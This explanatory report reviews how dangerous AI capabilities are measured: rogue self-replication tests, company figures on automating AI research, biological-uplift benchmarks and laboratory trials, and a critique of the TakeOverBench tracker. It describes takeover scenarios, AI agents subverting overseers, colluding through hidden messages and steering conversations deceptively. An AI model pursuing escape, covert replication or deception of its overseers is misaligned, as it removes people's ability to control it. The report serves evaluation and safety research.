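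The tests leave out much of what would make rogue replication difficult. Evaluators can't let a model steal real money or escape onto the internet, so they test separate skills in controlled settings. A model that passes each test may still fail to connect the steps, or to recover when one goes wrong. The tests also can't reproduce months of pressure from police, cloud companies and the model's developer. On the other hand, a model could fail the test of earning money and still keep running if a human sympathiser paid for its computers.

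### How much of AI research have companies automated?

Progress in automating AI research is easier to observe than progress toward self-replication, because companies already use AI to do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks are still a poor guide to how much of this research is automated. Most of them test programming and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. A high score also doesn't show how much more a company gets done, because people still have to combine the AI's work with the company's other work.

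Chan and colleagues propose estimating how much work AI has taken over inside companies from how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, instead of labour. They would check whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, to find out how automation affects safety. They would also track how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge of them, and what permissions those systems have.

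Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more code than people have time to review, or narrow it by doing routine work and freeing people to check the results. They recommend reading several measures together because no single one is enough. The share of spending on capital, for example, would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

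OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

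These results are consistent with the claim about an intern, because an intern can ask for help. But they show that the claim depends heavily on human direction, since agents working alone still failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day. Their success rate also varied a lot by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

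OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use and value the agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at public prices, up 62% from September. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. These figures show researchers find the agents very useful, but heavier use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

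Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the result depends partly on their judgement of Claude's work. In September the company said it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, the speed-up its capability threshold requires.

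### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, an outside investigator, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was, by October, improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

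The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the speed-up could be well below or well above the twofold threshold. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, which anyone relying on public models would have missed.

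METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cautions that part of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so both their finding and METR's conclusion about compute could be correct, but AI's share of the acceleration remains open to dispute.

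Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, people using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, overall progress could speed up much less. If a project's time is split equally between people's work and waiting for experiments, making the people 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

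Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a real danger if the details explain how to speed up AI research. But leaving them out means that the public has to trust METR's judgement for the strongest independent evidence on the subject.

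| Measure | Latest result | Source of the data | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 46% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12× | Anthropic's staff | The staff themselves |
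| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9× the earlier rate | Anthropic | METR |

All five measures depend on data from the companies, and only the last had an outside assessor. The companies have reasons to overstate or understate their figures, since a high figure may impress investors but could also put a company closer to a safety threshold.

### Benchmarks and untidy work

Most of the tests that show rapid progress have answers that a program can check. Tasks like these are easy to score, and developers can train models on them by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training is easiest. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

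METR's November update describes asking models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

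Naam argues that this gap makes forecasts from METR's chart badly misleading. From the companies' internal data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are more than 30 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

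Some of the difference comes from how people estimate a task's length. METR times newcomers, while a company's researchers know their own projects and might do the same work up to ten times as fast. That could explain much of the gap, but not a factor of 30.

The choice of 80% also matters. Fitting a curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, as in the worked example, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% time horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data and researchers may have given the agents different work in October. Still, agents seem to have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

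This difference affects the two routes to takeover unequally. A company can speed up its research with agents that fail half the time, if someone can easily recognise and discard the failures. An AI trying to survive in secret can tolerate few failures, so slow growth in reliability is more reassuring about rogue replication than about automated research. Companies can also compare benchmark scores with how agents perform in the company's own work, but nobody has comparable records of agents trying to survive without an operator.

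## How is pandemic-enabling capability tested?

The easiest way to test a model's biological ability is with written questions, which evaluators can give to every new model without recruiting anyone. In the most realistic test so far, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, half of them with access to AI, and evaluators counted how many finished the work. Other tests fall in between, such as having experts probe a model or asking people to write plans with and without its help. More realistic tests take longer, so their results are usually about older models.

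### Written questions

LAB-Bench is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, designed it to test scientific knowledge and the ability to do research tasks, such as finding a result in the literature, searching a database, interpreting a figure or working with a genetic sequence. Evaluators compare the share of questions a model answers correctly with the scores of PhD-level scientists.

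A high score on LAB-Bench shows that a model can do small, well-defined pieces of ordinary biology, but not that it could connect them or do as well without a list of answers to choose from. On ProtocolQA, the category about laboratory procedures, scientists scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 81%. On a version that OpenAI uses in which the model has to write its own answers, experts scored 54% and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8%. Models' accuracy is also 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench.

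### Troubleshooting laboratory work

People attempting unfamiliar laboratory work will make mistakes, so a model that can find and fix them is more worrying than one that only knows facts. BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in common laboratory protocols, and another model grades its answers (LLM Stats, *BioLP-Bench*). Human experts scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. But the experts were graduate students, so matching them means less than matching the PhD-level scientists who took LAB-Bench.

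BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA are meant to measure similar skills, but two models with similar ProtocolQA scores can differ twofold on BioLP-bench. A score on either test is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to troubleshoot experiments.

The UK AI Security Institute also compares models with PhD-level experts. By 2025 it had found that the best models outperformed these experts at answering troubleshooting questions, and that models with search and programming tools could increasingly design feasible laboratory protocols. The model and the expert work separately in these comparisons, so the results measure how good the model's advice is, but not whether a novice could understand and use it.

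### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has become a standard biological benchmark for AI companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure how well AI models can give practical help with virology experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, counts 279 questions, of which 172 require images, so a model that can't process images can attempt only 107.

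Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Experts answered questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except AI or their colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

This all-or-nothing scoring makes differences look larger than they are. If a question has six statements, someone who judges 90% of statements correctly will get the whole question right only about 53% of the time. The last column of the table converts each score into the accuracy per statement that would produce it, assuming for simplicity that every question has six statements and that mistakes are independent.

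| Who took the test | Score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.1% | 78% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 48.3% | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 47% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 56% | 91% |

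Claude Mythos Preview scored 2.6 times as high as the experts, but on these assumptions it was right about 91% of the statements and they were right about 78%. That is still a substantial lead, since the experts were working in their own fields. The model can give better written answers to difficult practical questions than most virologists can in half an hour. The test doesn't measure whether the model would identify a problem nobody had described to it, or whether the person asking could carry out its advice.

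Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it matches the experts' average. All four Claude models in the table score far above that, so the test can no longer provide reassurance about the strongest models. A higher score would add little, because Anthropic hasn't said what any level other than the experts' average would mean.

Automated scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. On one of two longer virology tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both its predecessor's 0.81 and Anthropic's mark of 0.80. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and often skipped details that the grading scheme rewarded, and it did not regard the lower score as a real loss of ability.

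### Novices answering the same questions

Evaluators can measure uplift more directly by giving a written test to people instead of to the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they had only the internet. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks, either with AI or without it.

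AI raised the novices' average accuracy across all the tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues say AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy a little more than tripled. On the VCT, the novices with AI outscored the experts, though the experts had a short time limit and the novices had ample time.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some of the others were rejecting good answers. An attacker who trusted the model more might therefore do better on written tasks, but in a laboratory that trust would set them back whenever the model was wrong.

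The novices with AI did no better than those without it on one task, a demanding virology design problem, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Everyone doing that task received the main scientific paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' usual advantage, which would mean that part of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source. However, they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

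### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help would be. They can follow up on the model's answers, change their approach, and notice errors that a fixed grading scheme would miss.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. They explored scenarios with consequences well beyond those of COVID-19 and rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no help beyond what textbooks or a simple web search would provide, a 2 meant specific help that would save an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. They also rated how feasible the resulting plans were.

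Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of ability at the CB-1 level. For CB-2, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three experts. The model's median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found the model very good at summarising research across several fields but poor at judging which ideas were practical. One said it had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure.

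These ratings have no control group. Each expert compares the model with the colleagues and sources they know, so one may give a 2 where another would give a 3. Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, the ratings are too high on the subjects where a novice would rely on the model.

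A high rating shows that a specialist found the model useful, but not that a novice would know what to ask. The plans also partly reflect the specialist's own knowledge. When experts tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, those who guided the model towards catastrophic scenarios also graded their feasibility. These limitations matter because Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 depends mostly on exercises in which people probe the model, as *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes for a later model.

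### Planning trials

In planning trials, which are more controlled, people write a plan or protocol with or without AI, and graders compare the results. The early trials found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over using the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, access to AI made no significant difference to how viable the attack plans were.

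Results became more worrying as models improved. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and hired the consultancy Deloitte to grade the plans. Participants who used a version of Claude without its safeguards did notably better than those with only basic internet resources, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined.

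By 2026, Anthropic was testing people with much more training. In its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. The grading scheme listed 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the whole procedure.

The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic reports that their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best protocol from either model still contained two critical failures. Working alone, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, so trained biologists added little to what it could write without them.

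Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Even at an average of 1.8, most protocols would probably not work. If each of the 18 possible failures independently had a 10% chance, which gives that average, only about 15% of protocols would avoid them all. At the actual average of 4.3, fewer than 1% would. Real mistakes aren't independent, and an attacker could correct a protocol after a failed attempt, so these figures only illustrate that a protocol can be much better and still not work. Anthropic also stresses that a large gap remains between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

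The trial of Claude Mythos 5 used whole scenarios and five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan was found to have critical gaps. No team worked without the model, so the main evidence of how much it helped is the teams' own reports.

The strongest sign that the model might replace rare expertise came from an exercise about defending crops. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an AI expert and had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

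If the six teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result is no evidence that non-specialists do better, but it would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is an informed guess, because no team tried the work without AI.

### Trials in a physical laboratory

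Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran one of the first trials to test physical skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine task with bacteria, using either an AI model or only the internet. The people with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial this small could have detected only a very large effect.

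The 153-person trial that Musheno's primer mentions was much larger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

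The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

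The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps in the work, and people with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

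### What "no significant difference" means here

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

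Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after the data were in. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The results are most consistent with a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of the time.

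The trial began in June 2025 with models that are now old, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two of the eight weeks. Since then, METR's time horizon for the best models has risen from a few hours to at least 16 hours. METR measures software tasks, so we can't infer from this how a 2026 model would do in the laboratory, but the rise is a good reason not to assume the 2025 result still holds. People also have more practice with AI now than the participants, who had only four hours of training in using it.

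No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026. The main obstacle is time rather than money, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people over a year to set up and run. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The writer proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used in between are still a good guide.

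### Why better answers helped novices so little

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored higher than expert virologists on the VCT. Few people would expect those novices to outperform them in a laboratory. Experts have practical skills that the VCT doesn't test, so a novice can outscore them without acquiring those skills.

Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, while a chatbot mostly has to describe these things in words.

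The novices also had to write their own questions. An expert who writes a benchmark question knows which details matter and describes the problem in the right technical terms, but a beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues think this partly explains the gap, along with beginners being less able to recognise a bad answer. On a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be correct.

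Participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph could help a model find a problem. However, neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have helped. Better training in how to use the models might have helped, but the trial could not test that.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Zhang and colleagues think AI may already be reducing the need for specialised expertise, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. They want developers either to show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to put much stronger safeguards in place. Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests can overstate how much novices gain in practice and that evaluators need to check them against physical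 work. But they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The laboratory trial is better evidence of what an untrained person could do with 2025 models. Many specialists had expected larger gains, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. Even a much larger effect would not lead directly to pandemics, because an attacker would face other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their estimate allows for those obstacles, but it is still a judgement about something that has hardly ever happened.

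The trial provides much less evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. They can ask precise questions, spot many of a model's mistakes and carry out its good suggestions, so a model's high scores on written tests may better indicate how much it would help them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that one of its models had improved an existing laboratory procedure, with people doing the physical work. No published laboratory trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI, although CB-2 is mainly about them. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work could be dangerous.

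## What does TakeOverBench measure?

TakeOverBench is a website that tracks AI models' scores on nine existing benchmarks and presents them as progress toward an AI takeover. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it on 22 January 2026. PauseAI wants to pause training of the most powerful AI systems until people can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate.

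Otto (2026) announced the site on behalf of both groups in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. He hoped it would raise awareness, tie takeover scenarios to objective data, inform researchers, policymakers and the public, and show where research is missing. PauseAI had taken a position on the question well before this, and its *About Us* page links to an article called "Why an AI takeover could be very likely". That is a reason to look closely at how the makers chose and scaled the benchmarks. The scores themselves come mostly from public leaderboards and the documentation that companies publish with their models.

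### How the makers built it

TakeOverBench's makers started from the nine dangerous capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper. According to the site, they then looked at dozens of public benchmarks and picked the most rigorous and relevant for each capability. The site still has nine entries because the makers split weapons acquisition into chemical and biological weapons and left out deception. Otto's announcement includes deception, and the home page gives no reason for leaving it out.

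Losing the deception measure matters because poor stealth was the main limitation of the AI agents that METR investigated inside four companies. A tracker that doesn't measure deception could miss the most important change even if all its scores were rising.

TakeOverBench describes four ways an AI takeover might happen and lists the capabilities each would need. It lists seven for a takeover using weapons of mass destruction and six for a takeover by persuasion. Both lists include situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. A takeover by AIs that collude from powerful positions would need only long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy, and a takeover by self-improvement would need only AI development.

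Each scenario has its own page with a short narrative and some references. The page for *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* cites a paper on how AI agents could hide messages to each other, with "multi-agent deception" in its title. Deception is therefore part of collusion in TakeOverBench's own source, but it isn't on TakeOverBench's list of required capabilities.

The site also projects the scores into the future. As TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page explains, the makers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the record scores on any benchmark that has a maximum, and an exponential curve where there is no maximum. Every projection starts from the newest record-holding model. The logistic curve has the form

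score = 100% / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *t* is the date, *m* is the date at which the curve passes 50%, and *k* sets how steep it is. The curve gets ever closer to 100% without arriving.

On self-proliferation, for example, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 28% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 68%. A logistic curve through just those two points (TakeOverBench's makers fit more) reaches 90% in October 2026, 95% in August 2027 and 99% in July 2029. The rise from 90% to 99% takes 33 months, longer than the 23 months in which the score rose by 40 points. That slowdown comes from the choice of curve and the test's fixed maximum, so it isn't evidence that the underlying ability will level off.

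### The scores in April 2026

On 3 April 2026 the site showed these scores:

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months since update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro with PiEvolve | 4 |
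| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Biological weapons development | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5, shown the crowd's forecast | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

TakeOverBench's percentages measure different things, so a high score for situational awareness and a low score for planning do not mean that AI is much further along on the first than on the second. Most of the percentages are the share of questions or tasks that a model got right. The planning score is a time horizon divided by 40 hours, and the political strategy score is a position between the worst and the best forecaster in a group.

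Even two ordinary test scores can mean very different things. The 48% in virology is more than twice the expert virologists' average, though it could be mistaken for half of what a dangerous model would need. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 43.8%. Otto calls human expert level "definitely a relevant boundary to cross". The makers mark that level on the charts for individual benchmarks where it makes sense, but left it off the home page because they thought it would make the page too messy.

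A record on TakeOverBench is the best published score, so a company can keep its models off the chart by not publishing their scores. Anthropic's Claude models hold six of the nine records. The team member who collected most of the data attributed this to Anthropic publishing more results. For example, the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 included a virology score, but the documentation for Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not.

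### How 60% became 12%

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so TakeOverBench's makers had to choose how many hours would count as 100%, and at launch they chose eight. At the time, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 60% of eight hours.

The same day, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, objected that eight hours was too low and pointed to METR's figure of 40 hours. The team member who had collected the data agreed that eight hours was "somewhat arbitrary" and said he had missed METR's figure. The 40-hour scale went live on 29 January, and the same model's score fell to 12%.

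| Model | 50% time horizon | Score if 8 hours is 100% | Score if 40 hours is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 60% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 150% | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 200% | At least 40% |

How near takeover looks on this row depends almost entirely on the end point chosen for the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 would have taken AI past 100% on the launch scale in February 2026, but a later and stronger model is less than halfway to 100% on the new scale, as far as METR could measure.

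The projected date also depends on the end point. If time horizons double every four months, going from 4 hours 49 minutes to eight hours takes about three months, and reaching 40 hours takes about a year. If they double every seven months, reaching eight hours takes about five months and reaching 40 hours takes about 21 months.

The makers deserve credit for fixing this within a week, and 40 hours has a better basis than eight. But METR's 40 hours is only a warning level, so a score of 100% on this row would still be some way short of the "end of human control" that Otto's announcement places at the end of the path.

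The time horizon estimate is also very uncertain. In a note published the day TakeOverBench launched, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 5% to 51% on the 40-hour scale. Each projection starts from the newest record-holder, so an error in that model's score shifts the whole curve. The ends of the interval are about three and a half doublings apart, which is 14 months at a doubling time of four months.

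### Does forecasting measure political strategy?

TakeOverBench tracks political strategy with ForecastBench, in which models estimate the probability of real future events. ForecastBench gives each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

TakeOverBench reverses this scale, so that the best forecaster in the data gets 100% and the worst gets 0%. A model's score therefore depends on who else took part. Suppose the best forecaster averages 0.08, the worst 0.20 and a model 0.17. If the scale is linear, the model gets 25%, because it is a quarter of the way from worst to best. If a much worse forecaster then joins with an average of 0.32, the model's score rises to about 63%, even though its forecasts haven't changed.

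A more serious problem is that every entry above 12% in TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* table is for a model that was shown human crowd forecasts. ForecastBench (2025) takes some of its questions from prediction markets, and it tests models on these both with and without the crowd's forecast. OpenAI's o3 scored 20% with it and 8% without it, and GPT-4.5 scored 21% with it and 6% without it.

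Hiding the crowd's forecast doesn't fully solve this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may find human forecasts in its training data or through a search tool, so a claim that it matches humans would be circular. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that copying market prices produces decent scores but reveals nothing about the model's own ability. Forecasting benchmarks can also reward gambling. If many questions depend on who wins a toss-up election, a model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win has a 50% chance of an excellent score.

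Even an accurate forecasting score would be a weak measure of political strategy, because forecasters don't have to decide what to do, win allies or respond when opponents change course. TakeOverBench's makers accept that ForecastBench "does not directly measure political strategy" but defend it as the best option available. They considered Welfare Diplomacy, a game that tests some aspects of political strategy, but were unsure how well it corresponds to real politics. That's a fair concern, though a negotiation game at least requires players to influence someone. Leaving this row blank would have been more informative.

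### Does a word game measure persuasion?

In MakeMeSay, a model has to get its conversation partner, another AI model, to say a secret codeword without the partner working out what is going on. A high score shows that a model can steer a conversation while hiding its purpose, so the game captures a little of the deception that the makers left off their list. But getting someone to say a word doesn't require changing their beliefs or getting them to do something they would normally refuse to do, which are the abilities Shevlane and colleagues were worried about.

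On TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page, the makers acknowledge that persuading a model may be qualitatively different from persuading a human. They ask researchers to test new models on people regularly, having found that existing studies with human subjects often don't compare several models. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes human experiments as the most realistic method, but expensive and ethically problematic when the topic is harmful. It regards simulated people as too unrealistic to stand in for real beliefs.

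The scores are also imprecise. The UK AI Security Institute hosts its own version of the game, and GPT-4o won 35% of the 20 games in one run. Its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. All seven scores on TakeOverBench are multiples of 5%, which is what 20 games per model would produce. If each model played 20 games, the leader's 60% isn't clearly different from the fifth-place model's 40%.

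### The other benchmarks

The remaining benchmarks match their capabilities better, though not equally well. The Situational Awareness Dataset directly tests much of what Shevlane and colleagues meant by situational awareness, such as whether a model can distinguish evaluation from deployment and recognise text it wrote itself. According to its *Situational Awareness* page, TakeOverBench uses a smaller version called SAD-mini, partly because the full set of over 12,000 questions costs too much to run and partly because no leaderboards included recent models.

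RepliBench is also a reasonable choice for self-proliferation. It has 86 tasks, while the main alternatives, from Google DeepMind and METR, have only a few each. However, TakeOverBench lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68%, even though the UK AI Security Institute judged in *RepliBench* that the model posed no credible threat.

For AI development, the top score on MLE-bench belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro running inside PiEvolve, a system built by Fractal AI Research. Counting such combinations is sensible because anyone trying to start an intelligence explosion would use the best supporting software they could get. But the score could rise because of better software around the same model, and MLE-bench covers only machine-learning engineering, which is one part of AI research. TakeOverBench uses only this score for its self-improvement scenario. AI companies' figures on how much of their own research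 they have automated are better evidence for that scenario, despite their flaws.

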